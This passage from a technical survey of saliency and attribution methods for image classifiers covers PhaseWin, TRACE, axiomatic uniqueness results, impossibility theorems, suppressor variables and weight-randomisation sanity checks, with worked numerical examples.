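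In June 2026, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, proved that the combined sufficiency and necessity objective cannot be submodular unless each region adds a fixed amount to it. The argument is short. For any set X,

F(X) + F(N \ X) = 1,

because the v terms cancel. In the table, the head has 0.55 and the body and snow together have 0.45. A region's gain on joining X must therefore equal its gain on joining everything outside X except itself. As X grows, this other set shrinks. If gains never rose as sets grew, they could never fall either, so they would have to be constant. The regions would then not interact in F, and a single sort would rank them.

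The husky photograph shows this failure. Adding the body raises F by 0.15 when the set is empty and by 0.25 when the set already contains the head, so returns increase. When the set contains both the head and the snow, adding the body again raises F by 0.15.

The theorem covers only two of LIMA's four terms, consistency and collaboration. With their default equal weights, these have exactly the form of F, with feature similarity in place of v. The theorem does not cover confidence or effectiveness, and a term with strongly diminishing returns could in principle outweigh the others.

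LIMA's proof relies on this possibility. It assumes that each region is so small that adding one barely changes the other three scores, so the diminishing returns must come from effectiveness. But effectiveness doesn't always have diminishing returns. Suppose a set contains two regions at distance 1 from each other, so its score is 2. Adding a copy of the first region lowers the score to 1, because the two are at distance 0. Adding a second copy leaves the score at 1, so the gain from adding a copy has risen from −1 to 0.

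Chen and colleagues assume that every added region contributes to the explanation, which may exclude such copies. However, a search that ranks the whole image has to add every region, including two near-identical patches of sky. The 63 per cent guarantee is therefore unproved for LIMA, although greedy search may still work well in practice. Gu and colleagues attribute its success to the fact that early gains increase the insertion area most, and greedy search picks the largest gain available at each step. They also found that on a sample image, the greedy curve for the vision model Florence-2 became steeper as the search added regions. This could not happen if the objective never fell and had diminishing returns.

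### PhaseWin: fewer runs for nearly the same order

PhaseWin saves time by not rescoring every remaining region at every step. It scores them all once at the start of each phase and adds the region with the largest gain to the ranking as that phase's anchor. It then puts regions whose gains are a large enough fraction of the anchor's into a pool, discards those with negligible gains, and leaves the rest for the next phase.

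The algorithm then goes through the pool in order of the gains it has already measured, rescoring only some of the candidates in a window of, for example, 16 regions. When a rescored gain falls too far below the current reference, the algorithm starts a new phase.

In the husky photograph, the first round gives gains of 0.45 for the head, 0.15 for the body and 0.10 for the snow. If the pool takes regions with at least 30 per cent of the anchor's gain, it includes the body but not the snow. Rescoring the body gives 0.25, so it is ranked second, and the snow is ranked third in the next phase. This takes five gain calculations, compared with six for greedy search, and the saving grows with the number of regions.

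Gu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of runs grows in proportion to n. The main assumption is that the regions fall into q groups, such as the parts of an object, and that the first region from a group brings a large gain while the others then add little. Each anchor therefore comes from a new group until no new groups are left, so there are at most q + 1 phases. If q doesn't depend on n, the total number of runs is linear in n.

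But this assumption conflicts with the symmetry behind their other theorem. A region adds exactly as much to F when it joins last as when it joins first, and for the head both gains are 0.45. Under the assumed structure, a region that shares its group with others should add a lot when it joins first and little when it joins last. Both can hold only if every group contains a single region, but then q equals n and the bound is quadratic again. The theorem could apply to an objective that measures only sufficiency, but not to the combined one used in the experiments. A second theorem, which says that PhaseWin's order is nearly as good as the greedy one, depends on the same assumption.

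The evidence that PhaseWin's number of model runs grows linearly with the number of regions is therefore experimental, and fairly good. With a fixed window, PhaseWin needed an average of 537 runs to explain the object detector Grounding DINO using 50 regions, 707 using 64 and 1,193 using 100. The greedy procedure of Visual Precision Search needed 2,549, 4,133 and 10,100. With 50 regions, PhaseWin's insertion area was 0.479, compared with 0.520 for greedy search and 0.441 for RISE.

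For classification, Gu and colleagues used 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs per network and divided each photograph into about 50 superpixels. One of the networks was CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision transformer trained to match pictures with captions.

| Method | CLIP insertion | CLIP deletion | CLIP runs | ResNet-101 insertion | ResNet-101 deletion | ResNet-101 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
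| Gradient | 0.440 | 0.478 | – | 0.465 | 0.364 | – |
| RISE | 0.636 | 0.316 | 5,000 | 0.608 | 0.243 | 5,000 |
| HSIC-Attribution | 0.676 | 0.262 | 1,536 | 0.613 | 0.223 | 1,536 |
| Greedy search | 0.824 | 0.139 | 1,736 | 0.793 | 0.145 | 1,744 |
| PhaseWin | 0.799 | 0.163 | 872 | 0.767 | 0.156 | 908 |

PhaseWin scores nearly as well as greedy search with about half the runs, and both score much higher than the other methods. Their lead is even larger on misclassified photographs when the target is the true class. On CLIP ViT-L/14, the insertion areas were 0.483 for greedy search, 0.429 for PhaseWin and 0.199 for RISE.

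Greedy search's advantage over PhaseWin comes largely from a minority of images. It led by more than ten percentage points of insertion area in 13.1 per cent of 27,000 comparisons, which accounted for 53.7 per cent of its total advantage. In the three most extreme cases, the network responded to small fragments, often of background, which greedy search found by rescoring everything. Merging the fragments into larger regions closed most of the gap, and Gu and colleagues conclude that the fine segmentation was at fault. However, if a network responds to scattered bits of background, a faithful ranking should put them near the top, as the slower greedy search did on these images.

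### TRACE: searching for the best k regions

Greedy search never takes back an earlier choice, so it can miss the best set of a given size. For example, in a photograph of a bicycle, the frame alone might score 0.4, each wheel alone 0.1, the frame with one wheel 0.5, and the two wheels together 0.9. A greedy search for sufficiency starts with the frame, so the best pair it can reach scores only 0.5. No ranking can put the best single region first and the best pair in the first two places, because the best pair doesn't contain the frame.

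*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) presents TRACE, a method that searches for a set of exactly k regions. TRACE draws 32 random sets, runs the classifier on each and keeps the seven with the highest target scores. In the next round, it is more likely to pick regions that appear often in those seven. Five rounds test at most 160 sets. With 64 regions and k = 8, there are about 4.4 billion possible sets, so TRACE returns the best set it found, which may not be the best possible.

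The set can serve as an explanation by itself or as the start of a full ranking. To build a full ranking, the algorithm sorts the chosen regions greedily, keeps just enough of them to reach 80 per cent of the set's score, and returns the others to the unranked regions. Greedy search or PhaseWin then ranks those.

A companion method, CoPAIR, merges the 64 regions into 16 groups of neighbours, scores each group and tests pairs of the most promising ones. Starting from larger pieces addresses the problem PhaseWin had with fragments, but a large group may include redundant content, so CoPAIR is mainly a way to start a full ranking.

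On correctly classified ImageNet photographs, starting from TRACE raised the insertion area of greedy search from 0.843 to 0.868 on CLIP ViT-L/14 and from 0.841 to 0.848 on ResNet-101. Starting from TRACE also took slightly fewer runs. These figures use 64 regions, so they aren't comparable with those in the table above. On CLIP RN101, a convolutional version of CLIP, the insertion area was 0.704 with CoPAIR, 0.685 with TRACE and 0.668 with greedy search alone.

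TRACE worsened the deletion areas on the two convolutional networks, raising them from 0.130 to 0.142 on ResNet-101 and from 0.046 to 0.072 on CLIP RN101. This is expected, because TRACE chooses its set by sufficiency alone.

Two further results show that a good insertion area only loosely constrains the choice of regions. On 100 photographs, greedy search alone had an insertion area of 0.839. Starting it from random regions lowered this only to about 0.825 or 0.827, so quite different starting regions can lead to nearly the same score. TRACE also finds different sets when k changes. The four top-ranked regions from a search for eight shared only 43 per cent of their members, on average, with the set from a search for four. Some of this difference may be sampling noise, but it also fits the earlier finding that many images contain several sufficient sets.

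Gu and colleagues applied TRACE to two vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Showing the models only the regions TRACE selected corrected 94 and 96 per cent of their wrong answers about whether an object was present.

### Scoring a method on its own objective

These methods do best on the quantities that they optimise. If all regions are the same size, the average of F along an order is

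½ (insertion area + 1 − deletion area).

For the husky, the order head, body, snow has areas of about 0.63 and 0.40, so this is about 0.62. A greedy search on F therefore optimises directly for the scores in the ImageNet table, using the same classifier and image, whereas RISE and the gradient do not. LIMA optimises for them less directly because it uses feature similarity and two extra terms, and TRACE optimises a single point on the insertion curve. The large leads over RISE show that RISE's order is far from the best for these tests, but they are weak evidence that the searched order is more faithful in any other sense.

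One reply, which Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) give in *Learn to Rank*, is that faithfulness should mean exactly this kind of measurable behaviour, so it is right to optimise it. They train a separate network to produce maps that score well on the insertion and deletion measures, replacing the sorting step with a smooth approximation so that derivatives can pass through it. They argue that other trained explainers learn from indirect goals or copy the biases of older methods. But they also vary the grid during training so that the network doesn't adapt to one way of dividing the image, and they take steps against pixel-level shortcuts, so an optimiser can evidently raise these scores in unwanted ways.

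Another argument for search is that it measures the classifier's score for every prefix. If the classifier gives "husky" 0.9 when it sees only the head and body, that result holds however the search found them. This supports the claim that those regions are sufficient for the prediction with the fill used in the search. But the deletion and insertion tests also have flaws, which a search may exploit.

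A fairer comparison would use a measure that the search did not optimise. *PhaseWin* reports one, μ-fidelity, which measures how closely the total importance of randomly chosen regions tracks the fall in the target score when they are masked. On CLIP ViT-L/14, the plain gradient scored 0.188, greedy search 0.174 and PhaseWin 0.172. The search methods may be at a disadvantage here, because μ-fidelity depends on the size of each region's score and a search only ranks the regions. Still, the gradient had the lowest insertion area in the ImageNet table, so the two measures identify different explanations as the most faithful.

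## What can be proved about attributions

Experiments on saliency maps are hard to interpret. If masking the top-ranked pixels barely lowers the score, the map may be wrong, the masked image may be too unlike the network's training images, or the network may behave oddly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives this difficulty as its reason for starting from axioms, properties that any reasonable attribution should have. The hope was that a few axioms would rule out every method but one.

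### Why the axioms leave a choice

Once the table of scores is fixed, the Shapley value is the only attribution that satisfies the axioms. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) proves this by breaking the table into simple pieces. In each piece, the score is a fixed amount if every region in a certain set is visible, and zero otherwise. The dummy axiom gives zero to regions outside the set, symmetry gives equal shares to those inside, and efficiency makes the shares add up to the fixed amount. Linearity then requires each region's attribution to be the sum of its shares across the pieces.

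The husky table breaks down into 0.6 for the head, 0.2 for the body, 0.3 for the snow, 0.1 for the head and body together, −0.2 for the head and snow together, and −0.2 for all three together. The snow's Shapley value is 0.133, the sum of its own 0.3, half of the −0.2 for the head and snow, and a third of the −0.2 for all three.

But the table depends on how the hidden features are filled in, so the uniqueness proof in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) assumes a given function that turns a list of visible features into a complete input. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out that researchers apply the Shapley value in many ways with very different results, which in their view makes the uniqueness theorem "meaningless". Some versions give credit to features that the model does not use.

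Suppose that two pixels have the same value in every photograph, and that a network's output is the value of the first. If an attribution method fills removed pixels with a fixed colour, the first pixel gets all the credit. If it fills them with realistic values inferred from the visible pixels, either pixel is enough to reconstruct the other, so each gets half. Sarpong and Commey note that the two kinds of fill give the same attributions only when features are independent, and neighbouring pixels rarely are.

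Integrated gradients has a similar history. *Axiomatic Attribution* acknowledges that other methods satisfy its two basic axioms, and argues only that integrated gradients is the canonical choice among methods that follow a path from the baseline to the image. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claim. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) rejects other researchers' further claims based on the theory of cost sharing. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restore uniqueness with four different sets of axioms.

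Even a correct uniqueness theorem doesn't determine which baseline to use. Suppose the target score is the sum of two pixel values, 0.9 and 0.2. With a black baseline of 0, integrated gradients scores the pixels 0.9 and 0.2. With a grey baseline of 0.5, it scores them 0.4 and −0.3, so the darker pixel counts against the prediction. Shapley values match these scores for each baseline. Both maps satisfy the axioms, so the axioms can't determine whether the darker pixel helped.

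The axioms also don't guarantee that a score predicts how the model responds to changes. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) considers a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. Shapley values give every feature an equal share of the output, whatever its value. If three features have the values 10, 1 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets a third of it. But adding 0.1 to the last feature doubles the output, while adding 0.1 to the first raises it by 1 per cent.

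### The impossibility theorem for behaviour near the input

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that when a method is complete and linear, as integrated gradients and SHAP are, a high positive score does not guarantee that increasing the feature would raise the output. Nor does a score of zero guarantee that changing the feature would have no effect, although many users make both inferences. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

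A model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Let the feature be the brightness of a patch, which is 0.5 in the image and 0 in the black baseline. Four models have the following outputs, with straight lines between the points:

| Model | Brightness 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 (the image) | 0.6 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
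| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.3 |

With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output for the image minus the output for the baseline. Models A, B and C therefore receive the same score, although brightening the patch raises A's output, lowers B's and leaves C's unchanged. Models A and D behave identically on inputs near the image but receive opposite scores.

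The general proof works the same way. Bilodeau and colleagues fix any behaviour near the image, then change the model elsewhere to give the attribution any value. Linearity lets them do this for one pixel of a larger model without involving the others. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore can't tell a model that rises near the image from one that falls. The worst-case sensitivity and specificity of any test based on the attribution add up to at most 1, no better than a coin toss.

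The theorem has two main assumptions. The feature must vary continuously in a neighbourhood of its value in the image, and at least part of the baseline must lie outside that neighbourhood. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the image with straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition. The theorem as stated doesn't cover regions that are only fully visible or fully masked.

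The theorem limits what people can infer from scores that satisfy completeness and linearity. Later papers sometimes misdescribe it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) states that it shows the two properties to be incompatible, but integrated gradients and SHAP have both. In the table, 0.3 is a contribution, which correctly measures how much the outputs of A, B and C rise between black and the image. It is a mistake to read it as a sensitivity, which the gradient measures. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably detects whether a model responds to sufficiently small changes.

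Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is about worst cases, and they accept that contribution and sensitivity might still usually agree in trained networks. But they offer two kinds of evidence that the problem also occurs outside contrived models.

One result concerns a simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a comes from a normal distribution. Under certain conditions on the baseline, the attribution and the derivative at x = 1 have opposite signs for at least a quarter of the models. For example, if n = 2 and the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the signs differ for about 31 per cent of the models.

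Bilodeau and colleagues also ran an experiment on convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. They changed single pixels by up to 10 per cent of their range and checked whether the maps predicted which direction of change would raise the output, and which pixels had an unusually large effect. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. But the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, did no better on images. On tables of data with roughly ten features, these three methods sometimes did much better than guessing.

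Completeness and linearity alone therefore can't explain the image results. A single pixel usually has very little effect, which may make the task hard for any map. The experiment also didn't test whole regions, such as a head or a patch of snow.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. Suppose we want to know whether changing a patch's brightness by up to 0.1 can move the output by 0.01, and we know that the output never changes faster than the brightness does. We can run the model at steps of 0.01 on both sides of the original value, which takes 20 extra runs. This can't miss such an effect, because the output can't move by 0.01 and return between two steps.

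The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels that may change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would be enough to detect a 1 per cent change in output with more than 90 per cent probability. This calculation assumes a known limit on how steeply the output can change, which is rarely available for a deep network. A narrower question can take far fewer runs. For example, finding out whether covering the watermark with a particular fill changes the prediction takes two.

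### Suppressor variables

Another common inference is that a highlighted feature must carry information about the class. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, show why this can fail. Let z be the true class, coded as 1 or −1, and let n be noise that has nothing to do with it. The model receives two features:

x₁ = z + n and x₂ = n.

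The model f = x₁ − x₂ equals z, so it is always right. The second feature contains only noise, so by itself it gives no information about the class, but the model couldn't remove the noise from the first feature without it. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

If z = 1 and n = 3, the features are 4 and 3. The gradient is 1 for the first and −1 for the second, so they look equally important. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients and the Shapley value assign them attributions of 4 and −3.

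A background patch could play the same role in a photograph. For example, a classifier might have to separate pale fruit from dark fruit in front of a plain wall. The fruit's brightness in the photograph depends on its colour and the lighting, while the wall's brightness depends only on the lighting. A good classifier could use the wall to correct for the lighting, and a saliency map would then highlight the wall. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, suggest lighting, weather and objects that partly hide the subject as possible suppressors in images.

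Highlighting the wall can be correct, because the model does rely on it. Replacing x₂ with zero changes the output from 1 to 4, so a map that left the wall out would be unfaithful. But it would be wrong to conclude that the wall is a spurious cue, as it would be if the pale fruit happened to have been photographed in front of brighter walls. Retraining the classifier to ignore the wall would make it less accurate. Wilming and colleagues point out that attribution methods don't distinguish between a spurious cue and a feature like this wall.

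Haufe and colleagues also question what it means for a model to "use" a feature in such examples. Turning up the lamp raises x₁ and x₂ equally and leaves the output unchanged, but repainting the wall changes only x₂ and shifts the output. Whether the classifier uses the wall therefore depends on which change we consider, and masking corresponds to repainting.

Wilming and colleagues also analyse a more general version in which the noise in the two features is only partly correlated. The best linear model can then give the suppressor more than twice the weight of the informative feature, so keeping only the highest scores doesn't solve the problem. They prove that the gradient, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations (the smallest change that would alter the decision) all assign importance to the suppressor, and they argue that LIME does too. A simple version of the test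 that removes features and measures the loss of accuracy also assigns importance to the suppressor, so a map that highlights a suppressor can pass such a test.

The Shapley value still gives the wall credit when the fill is realistic. The wall alone gives no information about the fruit, but once the fruit's brightness is known, the wall shows how much of that brightness comes from the lighting, and the Shapley value counts this as a contribution. The methods that do give a suppressor like the wall zero use statistics from the training data, such as the covariance between each feature and the model's output. These methods are harder to apply to photographs, where the same pixel may show wall in one picture and fruit in the next.

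*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the same problem in experiments on artificial data, where many popular methods highlighted suppressors. These proofs and experiments concern linear problems in which the suppressor is independent of the class. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that real suppressors may carry a little information about the class, which would make their correct score unclear.

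### Why some backward rules lose the class

Guided backpropagation gave almost the same map for "cat" as for "dog" in the photograph that Selvaraju and colleagues used. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains this result. It proves that, in a small convolutional network with random weights and many filters, the method approximately reproduces the input image, whichever class it is meant to explain.

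The proof goes through the image one patch at a time. The filters that respond to a patch all point partly in the direction of that patch and are otherwise random. The ordinary gradient adds these filters with random positive and negative weights, so they cancel out and leave noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative weights. The random parts of the filters still cancel, but the part they share, the patch itself, remains. Doing this for every patch reproduces the image.

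This works because convolutional filters are small, so a moderate number of them can reconstruct a patch. In experiments by Nie and colleagues, a convolutional network with 64 filters gave a clearer picture than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units.

The argument is looser for trained networks. Their filters respond to some patterns, such as edges, and ignore others, so guided backpropagation reconstructs only part of the image. In VGG-16, Nie and colleagues found that the weights leading into different units of the first fully connected layer had very similar distributions. They infer that backpropagating from any of these units gives nearly the same picture, so choosing another class makes little difference. This is consistent with their measurements on 10,000 ImageNet images, where switching between two random classes changed the gradient map far more than the guided backpropagation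 map. The guided backpropagation map also stayed almost the same when a tiny alteration to an image of a panda made the network classify it as a "busby".

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a different cause in versions of relevance propagation that pass on only positive contributions. Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose every layer has two units, one of which sends 0.7 and 0.3 of its relevance to the two units below, while the other sends 0.4 and 0.6. Starting with all the relevance on one unit for "cat" and on the other for "dog" gives:

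| Layers passed | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 | 0.700 and 0.300 | 0.400 and 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.610 and 0.390 | 0.520 and 0.480 |
| 5 | 0.572 and 0.428 | 0.570 and 0.430 |

After five layers, the two explanations are nearly identical. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the sequence, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix. A rank-one matrix turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same pattern, so the choice of class can affect only the overall scale of the map. Convolutions slow this convergence because relevance spreads only to nearby positions, and the map may still shift between broad areas of the image.

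On VGG-16 and ResNet50, the affected methods produced almost identical maps for the correct class and a random one. Among the altered backward rules that Sixt and colleagues tested, only DeepLIFT and the basic relevance rule without the stabilising ε avoided this. DeepLIFT propagates differences from a reference image, while the basic relevance rule is equivalent to gradient times input in ReLU networks without constant terms. Both DeepLIFT and the basic relevance rule keep negative contributions and let them interact with positive ones. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction from DeepLIFT, its maps also became insensitive to the class.

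Some researchers combine rules, using the basic rule in the fully connected layers and one that favours positive contributions in the convolutional layers, but this solves only part of the problem. On VGG-16, the later layers mostly changed how strong the resulting maps were in different areas, while the fine detail stayed the same. A user who relies on that detail may be looking at the structure of the image instead of the evidence for a class. Sixt and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, so their measurements don't show how newer rules for transformers behave.

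This failure is easy to miss because most ImageNet photographs contain one main object. A map that outlines that object looks right for the predicted class, and people rarely produce a map for a different class.

### Rankings across retrained models

Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of collinear features, meaning features strongly correlated with one another, can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking follows the importance scores of each model, a stable ranking stays the same when the model is retrained, and a complete ranking places one feature above the other in every pair. "Complete" here does not refer to scores adding up to the output.

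The proof takes a few lines and has been checked in the proof language Lean. Suppose one trained model gives feature j a higher score than feature k, and another gives k a higher score than j. A complete ranking must rank one above the other, say j above k. A stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to the second.

The theorem requires only a pair of models that disagree. Caraker and colleagues argue that collinearity makes such disagreement unavoidable for most kinds of model, because a model can rely on either of two similar features, and which one it relies on more depends on chance during training. If the features are perfectly interchangeable, each is equally likely to rank higher. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68 per cent had unstable rankings. Their remedy, DASH, averages the importance scores of independently trained models, usually 25 or more,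 and reports a tie when two features are interchangeable.

The same argument applies to images. If one network relies more on the husky's head and another on its body, no single ranking of head and body can be faithful to both networks. The low correlation between the SEAMS masks for different architectures suggests that networks do differ in this way. Neighbouring pixels are also highly correlated, so a network often has several nearly equivalent sources of evidence.

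Caraker and colleagues' numbers do not carry over to image classifiers, because they measure a feature's importance over a whole dataset. Income means the same thing for every loan applicant, but a pixel at a given position may show fur in one photograph and snow in another. Their argument that disagreement is inevitable also requires that swapping two features of a model gives another model of the same kind. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the image, so swapping two pixels generally breaks its structure. For neural networks, they claim the result only if training favours one feature in each correlated group.

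Stability is also not always desirable. Someone investigating why a deployed classifier made a mistake needs a map of that classifier, even if retraining would produce a different map. A map averaged over many networks shows what such networks tend to use, and may not match any of them. In Żołna and colleagues' dataset of side-by-side copies, such an average could attribute the prediction equally to both copies even though each network uses only one.

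## Tests that change the model or the image

The proofs show how some attribution methods can go wrong, but not how a given method behaves on a trained network. One way to find out is to change the model or the image and see how the map changes. The map should change if the network loses what it has learned, and should arguably stay the same if the network's output is unaffected. Neither test requires knowing the correct map, which researchers almost never have.

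### Randomising weights and labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of whether maps change when they should. For the model randomisation test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and compared an image's maps before and after. They started with the layer nearest the output and worked down until no learned weights remained, comparing maps at every step. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They also randomised single layers, leaving the rest of the network as trained.

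The label randomisation test compares a method's maps for two networks, one trained on the correct labels and one trained on the same images with their labels shuffled. The second network can only memorise the labels. "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports that it reached more than 95 per cent accuracy on the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. If a method gives both networks the same map for an image, the map can't be showing what links the image to its label.

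Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps using four measures. Two were rank correlations, which compare the order of the pixel scores, one on the signed scores and one on their absolute values. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the mean, variance and covariance of the scores in small patches. The fourth compared the directions of the edges in the two maps.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, as theory suggests such backward rules would. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. After training on shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation map looked different, but it still gave positive scores to most of the handwritten digit.

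Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In their maps of a junco photograph, the bird was still recognisable after several blocks of weights had been randomised. The rank correlation with the original maps stayed high when signs were ignored, but with signs it dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The two measures differ because both methods multiply by the image, so pixels with the value 0 score 0 whatever the weights. Take four pixels of a digit, two on a stroke with the value 1 and two in the background with the value 0. One network might give them the scores 0.8, −0.5, 0 and 0, and a random network −0.6, 0.7, 0 and 0. The ordinary correlation between these lists is −0.98 with signs and 0.91 without them, so maps that show only the size of each score would show the same digit for both networks.

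Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no trained network. The two looked strikingly similar, especially for guided backpropagation. The researchers attributed the similarity to convolution and illustrated this with a network that adds up the ReLU outputs of a single 3 by 3 filter. The derivative of that sum with respect to a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are active. In a uniform area every pixel has the same pattern of active ReLUs, so the derivative is constant, but at an edge the pattern changes. Even a random filter therefore produces a map with visible outlines. A map that outlines a bird is not evidence that the network has learned to recognise birds.

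### Objections to the test

The result for integrated gradients depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the attribution values. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) credit this point to Sundararajan and Taly (2018) in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The choice of similarity measure also matters. In the original experiment, Grad-CAM had about the same high SSIM as the two methods that failed, so the conclusion that it passed depends on the other evidence.

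Binder and colleagues show that SSIM also rewards noise. For each patch it includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A method that returned fresh random noise every time would therefore pass with a nearly perfect score. Gradient maps are noisy, so part of their good result may have nothing to do with the weights.

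Cosine similarity can make the opposite error and score two maps as similar when they rank the regions differently. Maps with the scores 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 rank the regions in opposite orders, but their cosine similarity is 0.99. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a similar result for a vision transformer with a built-in map. After full randomisation, the cosine similarity was still 0.963, although the rank correlation was negative and the top tenth of patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

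Another objection is that randomising from the top down leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to a patch of lake or grass, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map should leave that patch blank both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a neuron, and one group's activations are at least ten times the other's. Binder and colleagues proved that, with random weights, the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one at most about 3 per cent of the time.

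Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the logits remained strongly correlated with the originals, and the relevance propagation map barely changed. The network was still computing much the same outputs, so a map that changed completely would have been less faithful to it.

The task can also affect the result. If every photograph shows one object on a plain background, a trained and a random network may both respond mainly to the object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. The trained networks' maps highlighted the relevant object and differed from those of a random network. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed this version of the test.

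These objections weaken the test as a way to rank methods, but they don't show that guided backpropagation is reliable. Its map persists even when every layer is randomised, which unchanged lower layers can't explain. It also still has difficulty distinguishing "cat" from "dog", despite passing a two-object test. Binder and colleagues accept that a map should respond to the weights, but they recommend using the test only to check whether it responds at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

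### The revised tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) revised the procedure to address several of these problems. They adopted a normalisation from Binder and colleagues that preserves the signs of a map's scores and doesn't depend on the most extreme ones. They also randomised layers from the bottom up, so that no trained layer passes its features to a random one above it.

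Their first new version, Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomisation test"), reduces the advantage of noisy maps. It makes 50 slightly noisy copies of the image, averages their maps for each network, then compares the two averages. Gradient-based methods did worse under this version, while guided backpropagation's results hardly changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. So the noise that averaging removes explains only a small part of the original differences.

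The second version, Efficient MPRT, doesn't compare maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's scores into bins and computes the entropy

ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of scores in bin i. The result is the relative rise in entropy after full randomisation, (ξ_random − ξ_trained)/ξ_trained. If the trained network's scores fill two bins equally and the random network's fill four, the entropy doubles and the result is 1. The reasoning is that a random network has nothing definite to explain, so its map should be less orderly.

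The revision removes the bias of the similarity measures but also discards the positions of the scores. If a map's scores moved entirely from the husky to the snow but kept the same values, the result would be 0. The revision also doesn't settle the objection about tasks. Across two ImageNet networks and two small image datasets, no method was consistently best, and none became as disordered as a random map.

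### What a pass means

A program that seeded a random number generator with the network's weights would pass the model randomisation test, because any change to the weights would produce a completely different map. Its maps would still be worthless, which is why Sarpong and Commey call the checks necessary but not sufficient.

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, give a less artificial example. They randomised ten layers of a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, that classified photographs of cats and dogs almost perfectly. The change in the maps, measured as 1 minus the absolute correlation between old and new, ranged from 0.69 for Grad-CAM to 0.93 for GradientSHAP, so the maps clearly depended on the weights. They also selected as many top-ranked pixels as the animal's outline contained and counted how many fell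 inside it. Only 31 to 35 per cent did, depending on the method. The animals filled 30 per cent of the average picture, so random pixels would have done nearly as well. The maps may be wrong, or the network may use the background, and the randomisation test can't distinguish between these explanations.

The check is now routine in applied work. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition*, trained a small network to recognise 38 hand signs, and its Grad-CAM maps peaked on the signing hand. When they randomised the classifier head and the last of the network's four stages, the maps became nearly uniform. They conclude that the focus on the hand comes from the learned weights and not from edges in the photograph.

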